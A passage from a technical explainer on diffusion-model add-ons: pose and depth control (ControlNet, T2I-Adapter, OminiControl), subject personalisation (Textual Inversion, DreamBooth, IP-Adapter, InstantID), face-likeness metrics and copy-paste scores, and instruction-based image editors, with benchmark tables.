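Zhang and colleagues combined pose and depth this way without further training or special weights. The pose module placed the figure's limbs, and the depth module arranged the space around it. T2I-Adapter works similarly but gives each control an adjustable weight, so a user can, for example, make the sketch count for more than the colours. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that users must find good weights by hand.

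Additivity also explains why a trained ControlNet works on models it was not trained with. A community fine-tune of Stable Diffusion has different weights but the same blocks, connected in the same way, so the corrections still fit. Because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only modestly, the corrections also have roughly the same effect. Zhang and colleagues attached their ControlNets to two community models, Comic Diffusion and Protogen 3.4, without retraining. Mou and colleagues trained an adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used it with version 1.5 and with Anything V4.0, a community model. Sample pictures in both papers show that the transfer works, but neither paper gives accuracy scores for it, so some precision may be lost.

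The depth version of Stable Diffusion 2 lacks this flexibility. Stability AI added an input channel and retrained the model's own weights, which Zhang and colleagues say makes it hard to combine several controls or transfer them to community models. With separate modules, a new pose control works immediately with every fine-tune of the same base model, as existing controls do with each new fine-tune. Ten controls and a hundred fine-tunes give a thousand pairings without separate training for each.

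### A smaller and less accurate alternative

T2I-Adapter uses a small new network rather than a copy of the base model. The network converts the control image into features at four levels of detail and adds them to the U-Net's encoder. It has about 77 million parameters and takes up around 300 megabytes. Training took less than three days on four V100 processors. The adapter also needs less computation to run than a ControlNet, because it computes its features once per picture, whereas a ControlNet processes the changing noisy latent at every step.

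Mou and colleagues argue that such an adapter teaches the model no new ability to draw. Stable Diffusion struggled with the prompt "A car with flying wings", but they believe it already had the necessary knowledge and needed a sketch to specify the structure, which text could not do. Their smallest adapter supports this view, because it followed sketches with only 5 million parameters, which leaves very little room to store knowledge of how things look. If they are right, tests that use only text prompts underestimate what the published weights can already do.

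The smaller design is less accurate. Sangare and colleagues retrained T2I-Adapter, ControlNet and a newer method, OminiControl, and scored them on the same tasks. The table gives their results with the original training objectives.

| Method | Base model | Pose accuracy (higher is better) | Segmentation overlap, % (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-Adapter | Stable Diffusion v1 | 29.5 | 23.5 | 49.5 |
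| ControlNet | Stable Diffusion v1 | 58.0 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| OminiControl | FLUX.1 | 66.5 | 42.1 | 35.0 |

Pose control for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights date from 2022, was still improving in 2025. *CPO* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for the model on a 100-point measure of how well the joints in a generated picture match the requested pose. The original ControlNet scored 72.5. Lyu and colleagues trained it further to prefer the correct skeleton for a real photograph over a slightly wrong one, which raised the score to 88.0. Real photographs scored 92.5, so the new training closed about three quarters of the gap between the original ControlNet and real photographs.

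The gain was also large on a collection of mostly cartoon-style pictures, from 34.5 to 45.7 with a ceiling of 50.0, even though the additional training used only photographs. FID got worse on those pictures, from 32.2 to 39.9, and improved slightly on photographs. For segmentation maps, ControlNet++ (2024) had already raised the overlap from 32.6% to 43.6% by penalising differences between the requested map and the map extracted from the generated image. Lyu and colleagues raised it by about one more percentage point.

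An early 2023 assessment of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pose control would therefore have been well out of date by 2025, even though the base model's weights had not changed.

### Control for FLUX and Qwen-Image

Newer base models use transformers, which lack the U-Net's encoder, decoder and skip connections. Developers can still train ControlNet-style modules for them, but the modules are large. One for FLUX.1 has 3.3 billion parameters, more than a quarter of the base model's 12 billion, according to *OminiControl* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

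OminiControl adds the control image to the sequence of text and image that the transformer already processes. It encodes the control image with FLUX.1's own autoencoder and appends the result to the sequence, where the attention layers relate it to the picture. A small LoRA adapts the model to use this added input. It has 14.5 million parameters, about 0.1% of the base model, and Tan and colleagues trained it on two H100 processors. However, the longer sequence means that generating each picture takes more computation.

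For controls such as edges and depth, each piece of the control image gets the same position label as the matching piece of the picture. For a reference photograph of an object that should appear somewhere else, the design shifts the photograph's labels so that they don't overlap with the picture's labels. The same design can therefore handle both layout and subjects, which ControlNet was not built to do.

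Tan and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 photographs from COCO. They extracted edges or depth from each photograph, generated a new picture and measured how well its edges or depth matched.

| Method | Base model | Edge match (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-Adapter | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.22 | 1,560 |
| ControlNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.35 | 923 |
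| ControlNet Pro | FLUX.1 | 0.21 | 2,958 |
| FLUX.1 Tools | FLUX.1 | 0.20 | 767 |
| OminiControl | FLUX.1 | 0.50 | 537 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives OminiControl a different edge score, 0.38, for what appears to be the same setting. OminiControl ranks first with either score, although its developers ran the comparison. ControlNet Pro, an early third-party add-on for FLUX.1, followed edges and depth less accurately in this test than the original ControlNet did on a much older model, so a better base model did not automatically bring better control.

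A stronger base model seems to help once the method suits it. Sangare and colleagues trained OminiControl for 40,000 steps, compared with 200,000 for ControlNet, but OminiControl still scored better on pose and segmentation. They attribute its fast learning mostly to FLUX.1.

Black Forest Labs itself released FLUX.1 Tools in November 2024, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *FLUX Official Tools Suite Released* (2024), so the suite is not a community add-on. Outside developers such as XLabs-AI, with its *flux ControlNet collections*, also offered edge and depth controls for FLUX.1 [dev]. Black Forest Labs has since withdrawn its depth and edge models from its paid service and stopped maintaining them, but the weights remain available for download, according to the notice on its *Introducing FLUX.1 Tools* page.

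Qwen-Image also gained several control modules. InstantX's *Qwen Image ControlNet Union* handles edges, soft edges, depth and pose in a single module, whereas Zhang and colleagues had trained a separate ControlNet for each. InstantX trained it from scratch for 50,000 steps on 10 million pictures, 50 times as many as the small depth ControlNet needed. ComfyUI supported it from the first day, according to *Day-1 Support of Qwen-Image InstantX ControlNet*.

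ComfyUI's documentation also lists a single LoRA that gives Qwen-Image seven kinds of structural control. For the updated Qwen-Image-2512 base model, *Qwen-Image-2512-Fun-Controlnet-Union* attaches to just five blocks of the network and accepts seven kinds of control image, including poses, depth maps, scribbles and greyscale pictures. The accuracy comparisons above cover Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, so it is less clear how closely Qwen-Image follows these controls.

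## How did add-ons teach a model one particular person or object?

ControlNet lets a user choose a dog's pose, but it can't make the dog their own. A text-to-image model learns from an enormous number of captioned pictures, and most captions say "dog" or name a breed rather than an individual animal. The model learns what dogs look like in general, so the prompt "a dog" produces a plausible dog. If the training data included no photographs of the user's dog, no prompt refers to that animal.

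A more detailed description is rarely enough to reproduce a particular person or object. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce a yellow alarm clock with a large yellow 3 on its white face. After several rewordings of the prompt, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen could produce retro yellow clocks but still struggled with the 3.

For *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), Gal, Alaluf and colleagues asked online workers to describe objects well enough for an artist to recreate them, in at most 12 or at most 30 words. As prompts, the descriptions failed to capture the objects' likeness and made it harder to place the objects in new scenes. Gal and colleagues suspect that models respond to only part of a long prompt, so a detailed description of the object can crowd out the requested setting.

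### A new word for a frozen model

Gal and colleagues' own solution, Textual Inversion, leaves every weight in the model unchanged. A text encoder normally splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents it. Textual Inversion adds a made-up word, S*, and searches for the embedding v* that best reproduces the subject:

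v* = the v that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

This is the usual noise-prediction error, where z_t is a noisy version of one of three to five photographs of the subject and y is a neutral prompt such as "A photo of S*". Ordinary training reduces the error by changing the network, whereas Textual Inversion changes only the embedding of S*.

The search starts from the embedding of an ordinary word, such as "cat". It took 5,000 steps, or about two hours on two V100 processors. The user can then write prompts such as "an oil painting of S*", where S* stands for the particular person or object.

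Gal and colleagues found that the method often captured the gist of an object rather than its precise shape. Embeddings far from those of real words reproduced the subject more closely, but the images followed the rest of the prompt less well. Using two or three new words instead of one made the subject harder to place in new scenes, with little or no gain in likeness.

The researchers considered whether people could use Textual Inversion to forge pictures of private individuals, and concluded that it "does not currently preserve identity to the extent where this is a concern". That was reasonable for Textual Inversion, but the limit came more from the method than from the base model. DreamBooth, which changes the model's weights, soon produced closer likenesses with Stable Diffusion.

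### Retraining the model around one subject

Ruiz and colleagues developed DreamBooth mainly on Imagen, and outside programmers soon ported it to Stable Diffusion. The method fine-tunes the model on three to five photographs, each paired with the same prompt, such as "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare token.

The token must be rare because the model already associates ordinary words such as "special" with other things. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" is not much better, since the text encoder may split it into single letters that also have associations. Ruiz and colleagues therefore picked rare tokens from the encoder's vocabulary.

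The word "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about how dogs move and look from behind. Training on a backpack labelled with the wrong noun, such as "can", produced some cylindrical backpacks. With no noun, the model had difficulty learning the subject.

But fine-tuning on "a [V] dog" can also change what "dog" means to the model. DreamBooth counters this with a second term in its training loss, the quantity that training minimises:

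w_t ‖x̂_θ(α_t x + σ_t ε, c) − x‖² + λ w_t′ ‖x̂_θ(α_t′ x_pr + σ_t′ ε′, c_pr) − x_pr‖²

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a photograph of your dog, and c is the encoded prompt "a [V] dog".
- x_pr is a picture that the original model generated from the prompt "a dog", and c_pr is that prompt in encoded form.
- α and σ mix the pictures with random noise, ε and ε′, and w sets how much each time step counts.
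- x̂_θ is the model's estimate of the clean picture.
- λ sets the importance of the second term.

The first term teaches the model to draw your dog. But every training prompt contains both "[V]" and "dog", so the model may associate your dog's markings with either one. When Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the first term alone, the prompt "a dog" produced the dog in the training photographs.

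The second term, the prior-preservation loss, uses pictures from the original model to preserve what it learned about dogs in general. Before fine-tuning, the original model generates about 1,000 varied pictures from the prompt "a dog". During fine-tuning, the model must still be able to reconstruct those pictures when given the same prompt. If it starts turning every dog into yours, the second term increases. Both terms can stay small only if the model associates your dog's distinctive features with [V].

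Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion this way took about five minutes on an A100. The original DreamBooth changes all the model's layers, but *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) describes training one LoRA per subject as a common approach for open-weight models.

### How close DreamBooth came to real photographs

Ruiz and colleagues tested DreamBooth on 30 subjects, with 25 prompts per subject and four pictures per prompt. They measured likeness mainly with DINO, a network trained to tell pictures apart without captions or labels. The score is the average similarity between DINO's embeddings of the generated and real pictures. CLIP-I is the same calculation with embeddings from CLIP, which was trained on captions and may therefore give two different yellow clocks nearly identical embeddings. CLIP-T is the usual CLIP score for how well a picture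 matches its prompt.

| Pictures | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of the same subject | 0.774 | 0.885 | Not applicable |
| DreamBooth on Imagen | 0.696 | 0.812 | 0.306 |
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.305 |
| Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion | 0.569 | 0.780 | 0.255 |

Textual Inversion scored 0.205 below real photographs on the DINO metric. DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion scored 0.099 higher than Textual Inversion, closing 48% of that gap, but it closed only 22% of the corresponding gap on the CLIP-I metric.

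People also preferred DreamBooth's pictures. The researchers showed them 600 pairs, each with one picture from DreamBooth and one from Textual Inversion, both using Stable Diffusion, and took the majority view of three people on each pair. DreamBooth won 68% of the comparisons for fidelity to the subject and Textual Inversion won 22%, with 10% undecided. For fidelity to the prompt, DreamBooth won 81% and Textual Inversion won 12%.

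The human results are stronger evidence than the DINO scores, because DINO's correlation with human preference was only 0.32, slightly better than CLIP-I's 0.27. At that level, DINO accounted for about a tenth of the variation in people's preferences. DINO scores averaged over thousands of pictures can still rank two methods correctly, but the 48% figure is only a rough measure of visible likeness.

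DINO scores also show that the prior-preservation loss made other members of a class look less like the subject. On 15 subjects with Imagen, the researchers compared each subject with randomly generated members of its class, such as other dogs. The average similarity was 0.664 without the loss and 0.493 with it. The loss also made images of the subject itself slightly less accurate, lowering their score from 0.712 to 0.684.

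The number of photographs mattered more for some subjects than for others. A corgi's score rose from 0.798 with one photograph to 0.876 with four, while an unusual backpack's rose from 0.494 to 0.604. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the base model already knew each kind of subject. Some failures remained, such as a backpack that changed colour with its surroundings.

The 30 subjects were 21 objects and 9 pets, so the results are weak evidence about human faces, where small errors can make a picture look like someone else. The table compares two add-ons but has no score for unmodified Stable Diffusion with a prompt such as "a dog", so it doesn't show how much either one improved on the base model.

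In a later test on pictures of people, *BeyondFacial* (2025) reports DINO scores of 0.134 for unmodified SDXL and 0.512 for SDXL with a new add-on. The base model, method and subjects all differ from Ruiz and colleagues', so these results cannot supply the scores missing from their table. But they suggest that, for a specific person, most of the measured similarity can come from the add-on.

### Reading a photograph at the time of use

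Textual Inversion and DreamBooth need a new training run for every subject. Encoder adapters need one large training run, after which a user can supply any photograph along with the prompt.

*IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used design, developed at Tencent. CLIP's image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding, and a small trained network converts that embedding into four tokens. The design must then feed these image tokens into a model built to take text.

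Earlier adapters had simply added the image tokens to the text tokens, so that both passed through the same cross-attention layers. But the matrices that produce keys and values in those layers, W_k and W_v, had learned to work with text. Ye and colleagues argue that information specific to the image gets lost this way. IP-Adapter gives the image its own keys and values:

Z_new = Attention(Q, K, V) + λ · Attention(Q, K′, V′)

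- K = c_t W_k and V = c_t W_v come from the text tokens c_t, through the original frozen matrices.
- K′ = c_i W′_k and V′ = c_i W′_v come from the image tokens c_i, through new trainable matrices.
- Q comes from the picture that the model is generating and is the same in both parts.
- λ sets the strength of the photograph's influence. At λ = 0, the model works exactly as it did before.

This design is called decoupled cross-attention because text and image have separate attention operations. The new matrices start as copies of the text ones, which speeds up training. Ye and colleagues added them to all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained the adapter on about 10 million captioned pictures. The adapter has about 22 million parameters and works with ControlNet and with other fine-tunes of the same base model.

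On COCO photographs, IP-Adapter's pictures had a CLIP-I similarity of 0.828 to the reference, compared with 0.810 for a fully retrained version of Stable Diffusion and 0.648 for T2I-Adapter's style module. CLIP-I is biased towards IP-Adapter because the adapter uses a CLIP encoder to process its reference pictures. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter reproduces the content and style of a photograph but cannot match a particular subject as consistently as Textual Inversion or DreamBooth.

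CLIP is a poor choice for faces because it mostly captures broad features such as composition, style and colour. A face-recognition network is more suitable because it is trained to give similar embeddings to photographs of the same person, even when the lighting or expression changes, and different embeddings to photographs of different people.

*InstantID* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used such an embedding in two ways. It supplied the embedding to a module like IP-Adapter, in place of the CLIP embedding. It also introduced IdentityNet, a modified ControlNet whose control image marks just five points: the eyes, the nose and two points on the mouth. The image has so few points in order to set the face's rough position without fixing details such as whether the mouth is open. IdentityNet receives the face embedding instead of the text prompt, so that descriptions of the background do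 not interfere with the face.

Wang and colleagues trained both parts on about 60 million pictures with 48 H800 processors, while SDXL itself stayed frozen. The training was expensive, but they had to do it only once. Anyone using InstantID needs just one photograph of a person and no further training.

Wang and colleagues showed sample pictures in which InstantID matched or surpassed celebrity LoRAs from a model hub, but they published no likeness scores or user study to support the comparison. They also acknowledged that the face embedding mixes identity with age and gender, which makes these traits hard to change separately.

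### Measuring likeness to a person

Researchers usually measure likeness with face-recognition networks too. The network, often one called ArcFace, converts the generated face and a real photograph into embeddings a and b, then compares their directions:

similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Identical faces score 1 and unrelated ones should score close to 0. But two real photographs of the same person score well below 1, because expression, make-up, lighting and the angle of the head all change the embedding. *WithAnyone* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark MultiID-Bench, on which such pairs averaged 0.521.

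A score above this level can therefore mean that a method is copying the photograph. Many adapters learn by reconstructing a picture from a face cropped from it, and the easiest solution is to reproduce the crop. Such an adapter may keep the expression and head position of the reference photograph even if the prompt describes different ones. If researchers measure only similarity to that photograph, copying improves the score.

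MultiID-Bench has 435 test cases with one to four people. Each includes a reference photograph of every person, a different real photograph as the target, and a prompt that describes the target. The method sees the references and the prompt but not the target. Xu and colleagues use similarity to the target as their main measure, and they add a measure of copying:

copy-paste = (θ_gt − θ_gr) / θ_tr

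Each θ is the angle between two embeddings, where g stands for the generated face, t for the target and r for the reference. A score of 1 means the generated face is identical to the reference, and −1 means it is identical to the target. InstantID's average similarities correspond to angles of 62.4° from the target and 42.8° from the reference, and the two real photographs are 58.6° apart. The formula gives (62.4 − 42.8) / 58.6 = 0.33, close to the published average of 0.337.

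### InstantID and its successors

Later open methods include PuLID and several that add new modules to FLUX. Xu and colleagues built WithAnyone, which trains on pairs of different photographs of the same person to discourage copying. For the same purpose, *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) replaces up to half the reference faces with other photographs of the same people and degrades the references, for example by blurring them. The table gives scores for pictures of one person.

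| Method | Similarity to target (higher is better) | Similarity to reference | Copy-paste (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID (2024) | 0.464 | 0.734 | 0.337 |
| PuLID (2024) | 0.452 | 0.705 | 0.315 |
| UMO (2025) | 0.458 | 0.732 | 0.359 |
| WithAnyone (2025) | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.144 |
| AnyPhoto (2026) | 0.448 | 0.600 | 0.176 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, without an add-on | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.099 |
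| GPT-4o, a closed model | 0.425 | 0.579 | 0.178 |
| The reference photograph, unchanged | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The five add-ons differ by only 0.016 in similarity to the target, and two years of further work brought no improvement on InstantID by this measure. But WithAnyone and AnyPhoto copy about half as much, so they should give the user more freedom to change a person's expression or pose.

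WithAnyone and AnyPhoto, both built on FLUX, also score well above FLUX.1 Kontext without an add-on. Kontext has a different design, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much community add-ons improved results. It does show that specialised add-ons still improved likeness after developers had started to build the ability into their models.

The main measure, similarity to the target, has a weakness. Returning the reference photograph unchanged would score higher than any of these methods did, as the last row of the table shows.

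Yuan's tests of partly built versions of AnyPhoto, on pictures of three or four people, show the same problem. One version pasted the reference faces into the picture, and the faces hardly changed style when the prompt asked for line art. Yet this version scored higher than the finished method for similarity to the target, at 0.494 compared with 0.424. The copying showed up in its copy-paste score, which was 0.518, compared with 0.186 for the finished method.

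### What face-recognition scores miss

Many developers train their methods to do well on the same kind of measure they later use for testing. WithAnyone and AnyPhoto both include ArcFace similarity in their training loss. *UMO* (2025) describes a system trained with a reward for matching faces, and UMO has the highest copy-paste score in the table. A method trained this way may learn features that affect the network's output but that people would hardly notice.

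The choice of network can favour a method even without such training. *PSTF-AttControl* (2025) reports a likeness score 0.033 higher than InstantID's. It measured likeness with antelopev2, the face model that InstantID uses for its embeddings. This probably helped InstantID, so the new method's true advantage may be larger.

Changing the network that scores the faces can also change the ranking. In a comparison of face-transfer methods, *MYSTIQUE* (2026) reports that its own model did best under ArcFace and AdaFace among results that scored below a real photograph. Under FaceNet, three competitors scored higher. The test faces came from FaceNet's training data, so its ranking may be less reliable.

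Famous faces cause a different problem. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.445, for similarity to the target in pictures of three or four people, but Xu and colleagues left it out of the ranking because it had already learned some of the faces from television series. Its score therefore partly reflects this earlier training rather than an ability to learn a new face from a photograph.

Face-recognition networks also ignore the rest of the picture. According to *BeyondFacial*, InstantID tends to produce close-ups of the head and reduce the requested scene to a backdrop. This would not lower its face-similarity score. In the OmniContext benchmark, an AI model gives marks out of ten for following the prompt and keeping the subject consistent. InstantID had the lowest overall score in Xu and colleagues' comparison on this benchmark, 4.35, while WithAnyone scored 6.52 and FLUX.1 Kontext 7.94.

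### Judgements by people

Human judgements avoid some of these problems, but few exist for these methods, and most come from developers comparing their own work with competitors'. Xu and colleagues report favourable user-study results for WithAnyone's likeness. *HiFi-Portrait* (2025) reports that participants preferred its new method for likeness, control of the face and attractiveness.

People may also disagree about whether two faces look alike. *AlignFace* (2026) criticises existing measures for assuming that everyone judges likeness the same way, and proposes one fitted to the judgements of different groups. The new measure matched those judgements better than earlier ones did, which suggests that a single likeness score cannot represent everyone's view.

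Ren and colleagues argue that strangers can compare a generated face with a reference photograph but may miss subtle features that friends would notice. They therefore asked only the subjects and people who knew them to compare pictures. The study covered ten people and about 1,000 pairs of pictures.

Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells the personalisation system whose pictures ranked first. The raters judged likeness together with picture quality and how well the pictures matched the prompt, so the ranking does not measure likeness alone.

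The company's automatic tests on about 300 people also included LoRAs trained on individuals for FLUX.2 and two other open-weight models. The LoRAs improved likeness for several models, but the results varied more between people and tasks than Phota's did, and the pictures sometimes looked less realistic. Likeness fell sharply when the researchers combined LoRAs to show several people together.

The tests gave Phota's system an advantage over closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. When generating new pictures, those models received one reference photograph, while Phota's system and the LoRAs learned from a set of photographs of each person. Ren and colleagues measured likeness against the average embedding of that same set. GPT-Image-2's score rose from 0.64 to 0.78 with Phota's system, but some of this gain may come from the additional photographs.

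## How did text-to-image models become image editors?

InstantID and similar add-ons take a person from a photograph and generate a new picture around them. An image editor starts from the photograph itself and should change only what the user asks for. *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing a cotton shirt with a silk one, which should change the fabric and its sheen but not the wearer's identity, the background lighting or the layout of the scene.

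An image editor has to make the requested change while preserving the rest of the picture, and these aims conflict. Generating a new picture from a prompt allows any change but preserves nothing of the original. The editor also can't simply freeze everything else, because many edits need changes that the user didn't mention, such as a shadow under an added dog.

By default, text-to-image models preserve very little of an image when the prompt changes. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) points out that if a user asks for a cat and then adds only the word "black" to the prompt, the second picture may show a completely different animal.

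### Editing without training

SDEdit, the procedure behind Stable Diffusion's img2img, adds noise to a photograph and has the model remove it while following a new prompt. For a flow-matching model such as FLUX.1, the starting point is

z = (1 − s)x + sε

Here x is the photograph's latent, ε is random noise and s is the strength, between 0 and 1. Noise hides fine detail first and the overall layout last. At a low strength, most of the photograph survives and the model can make only small changes. Raising the strength lets the model turn a horse into a dragon, but it may also give the rider a new face. SDEdit adds noise evenly across the whole picture, so it can't protect the rider while changing the horse.

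Prompt-to-Prompt reuses the model's attention maps, which link each word to parts of the picture. It generates a picture from "photograph of a girl riding a horse" and saves the maps. It then generates a second picture with "dragon" in place of "horse", reusing the maps for some of the denoising steps so that the dragon appears roughly where the horse was. Reusing the maps for more steps keeps the pictures more alike, but edits that move or reshape objects require reusing them for fewer steps.

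A real photograph has no attention maps to reuse, because the model didn't generate it. Inversion methods run the denoising process backwards to estimate the noise that the model would have turned into the photograph. They can then regenerate the image with a new prompt and reuse the attention values from the original. Small errors in the inversion can distort the result. RF-Solver, a method for flow-matching models, is designed to reduce them.

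These methods need no training, but they generally require a description of the finished picture rather than an instruction such as "remove the hat". For inpainting, the user also marks part of the photograph with a mask, and the model fills that area to match the prompt and the surroundings. The program can copy everything outside the mask from the original, so the model doesn't have to preserve it. However, the model redraws everything inside the mask, and a shadow outside the mask stays even if the object that cast it is gone.

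### InstructPix2Pix

With InstructPix2Pix, the user only has to say what should change. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), a survey, calls it the first study to learn editing from human instructions. Training required many examples of an instruction with a picture before and after the edit, which were hard to collect. Brooks and colleagues used two existing models to generate them:

1. The researchers took 700 captions from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. For each, they wrote an edit instruction and a caption for the edited picture.
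2. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on these examples and used it to write instructions and new captions for many other captions. For the girl on the horse, it could write "have her ride a dragon" and the matching new caption.
3. Stable Diffusion turned each pair of captions into pictures, with Prompt-to-Prompt keeping the two alike. Since the right amount of sharing differs between edits, the researchers generated 100 pairs of pictures per pair of captions, sharing attention maps for a random 10–90% of the steps.
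4. They used CLIP to select pairs in which the change between the pictures matched the change between the captions.

This process produced 454,445 examples. Brooks and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them, using the instruction in place of the usual caption. They added input channels for the original photograph to the network's first layer and started the new weights at zero, much as ControlNet later did with its zero convolutions. In effect, they trained the model to make edits directly from an instruction, whereas Prompt-to-Prompt had used two full captions.

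InstructPix2Pix has separate guidance scales for the photograph and the instruction. During training, the researchers left out the photograph in 5% of examples, the instruction in another 5% and both in a further 5%. The model can therefore predict the noise with or without each input, and the program combines three such predictions:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅, ∅)
 + s_I · [ε_θ(z_t, c_I, ∅) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅, ∅)]
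 + s_T · [ε_θ(z_t, c_I, c_T) − ε_θ(z_t, c_I, ∅)]

Here c_I is the photograph, c_T is the instruction and ∅ is a missing input. The first bracket is the change the photograph makes to the prediction, and the second is the further change the instruction makes. Raising s_I keeps the result closer to the photograph, while raising s_T strengthens the edit. If both are 1, the other terms cancel and leave the ordinary prediction, ε_θ(z_t, c_I, c_T).

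The scales let the user choose a compromise between preserving the original image and making the requested change, but the two goals still conflict. Brooks and colleagues therefore reported a curve instead of a single score. They fixed s_T at 7.5, varied s_I from 1.0 to 2.2, and plotted similarity to the original against how well the change matched the request.

InstructPix2Pix, trained entirely on synthetic pictures, could edit real photographs in seconds. But Batifol and colleagues argue that methods trained on synthetic pairs inherit the weaknesses of the process that generated those pairs, which limits the variety and realism of their edits.

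### Small adapters for FLUX.1

Transformer models offered a route that needed less training. *In-Context LoRA for Diffusion Transformers* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that FLUX.1 [dev] could already generate several related panels in one picture, with mostly consistent people, lighting and style. Its hypothesis was that the model needed only a little training to do this reliably.

For each task, such as drawing storyboards or placing a logo on products, Huang and colleagues collected 20 to 100 sets of related pictures. They joined each set into one large picture, gave it a single caption describing all the panels, and trained a rank-16 LoRA. Training ran for 5,000 steps on one A100 with four examples per step, so it went through each set 200 to 1,000 times.

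To work from an existing picture, the user puts it in one panel and has the model fill in the others using SDEdit. The panels were sometimes less consistent than when the model generated them all together. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the fixed panel cannot adapt to the new ones. They published sample pictures but no benchmark scores, so it is hard to say how often the method works.

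*In-Context Edit* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025; a different group from ControlNet's developers) turned the panel idea into a general editor. It uses FLUX.1 Fill, Black Forest Labs' inpainting model. The method puts the photograph in the left half of a double-width picture, masks the right half, and uses a prompt that describes the right half as the same scene with the requested edit.

Without any training, this worked only occasionally. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored the success of the edits at 0.14 with the bare instruction and 0.24 with the two-panel prompt. The researchers then trained an adapter on about 50,000 public examples, 9,000 from the MagicBrush dataset and the rest from OmniEdit.

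A single ordinary LoRA with 240 million parameters raised the score to 0.60, but style changes and removals remained difficult. The final design therefore uses four alternative LoRAs in part of each attention block and a small network that chooses between them. It scored 0.68 with 214 million trainable parameters, less than 2% of FLUX.1's 12 billion.

The table compares methods on the test set from Emu Edit, a closed model from Meta. DINO measures similarity to the original photograph.

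| Method | Training examples | DINO similarity | Success score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill with the two-panel prompt | None | 0.659 | 0.24 |
| RF-Solver Edit, an inversion method for FLUX.1 | None | 0.683 | 0.32 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 450,000 | 0.773 | 0.36 |
| UltraEdit, based on Stable Diffusion 3 | 3 million | 0.847 | 0.54 |
| In-Context Edit | 50,000 | 0.866 | 0.68 |
| Emu Edit | 10 million | 0.844 | 0.72 |

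In-Context Edit nearly matched Emu Edit using 0.5% as much editing data. It outperformed InstructPix2Pix partly because it had a better base model, but that model, FLUX.1 Fill, did worse than InstructPix2Pix on its own, so the adapter clearly mattered. In-Context Edit also came closest to the correct pictures on the MagicBrush test set, though training on other MagicBrush examples probably helped.

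The similarity scores should be read with caution. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the part of the adapter with the four alternative LoRAs, the edited pictures were more similar to the originals, with a CLIP-I score of 0.929 instead of 0.907. But the success score fell from 0.68 to 0.51, so some of the extra similarity probably came from edits the model failed to make.

In-Context Edit improved its results further by starting several edits from different noise, running each for a few steps, and having a vision-language model, Qwen-VL-72B, pick the most promising one to finish. It then scored 78.2 on a combined measure of editing and picture quality, compared with 75.7 for SeedEdit, a closed commercial editor. Without this selection, it scored slightly below SeedEdit.

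### How close the adapter came to FLUX.1 Kontext

FLUX.1 Kontext, Black Forest Labs' own editor, came out about two months after In-Context Edit. The company trained a FLUX.1 text-to-image checkpoint on millions of examples, each with an original picture, an instruction and a target picture. Kontext appends the encoded original to the transformer's sequence, as OminiControl does with control images, but always gives it separate position labels.

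Batifol and colleagues tested Kontext on their own benchmark, KontextBench, which has 1,026 tasks based on 108 pictures. Human raters ranked the two service-only versions, [pro] and [max], best at local edits, text edits and keeping a character recognisable. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 did better at edits that affect the whole picture. Kontext's failures included adding milk foam to a coffee when told to move it to the left. After six successive edits, its pictures could have visible flaws.

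ImgEdit, an independent benchmark with 734 test cases in nine categories, allows a direct comparison between the adapter and the official editor. GPT-4.1 scores each result from 1 to 5 on instruction following, picture quality and detail preservation. In the table, the results for the last three models come from *Mage-Flow* (2026), and the rest come from the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025).

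| Editor | Developer | ImgEdit score |
|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | Outside researchers, using Stable Diffusion | 1.88 |
| In-Context Edit | Outside researchers, using FLUX.1 Fill | 3.05 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [pro] | Black Forest Labs | 4.00 |
| GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | 4.20 |
| Qwen-Image, editing version | Alibaba | 4.27 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] base 4B | Black Forest Labs | 3.80 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | Alibaba | 4.31 |
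| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | Alibaba | 4.51 |

In-Context Edit closed about 55% of the gap between InstructPix2Pix and Kontext [pro]. It fell furthest behind Kontext on instructions that combined several edits, scoring 2.04 to Kontext's 3.68. It came closer when adding an object, scoring 3.58 to Kontext's 4.25.

The adapter may have been closer to Kontext [dev], the version people could download. *Generative Visual Chain-of-Thought for Image Editing* (2026) reports that [dev] scored 6.00 out of 10 on another benchmark, GEdit-Bench, while [pro] scored 6.56. The outside researchers had produced a useful editor before the official one came out, but large-scale training still gave clearly better results.

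### How a high total can hide a failure

GEdit-Bench gives each edit two scores from 0 to 10. One is for semantic consistency (SC) and the other for perceptual quality (PQ), meaning how good the picture looks. The overall score is

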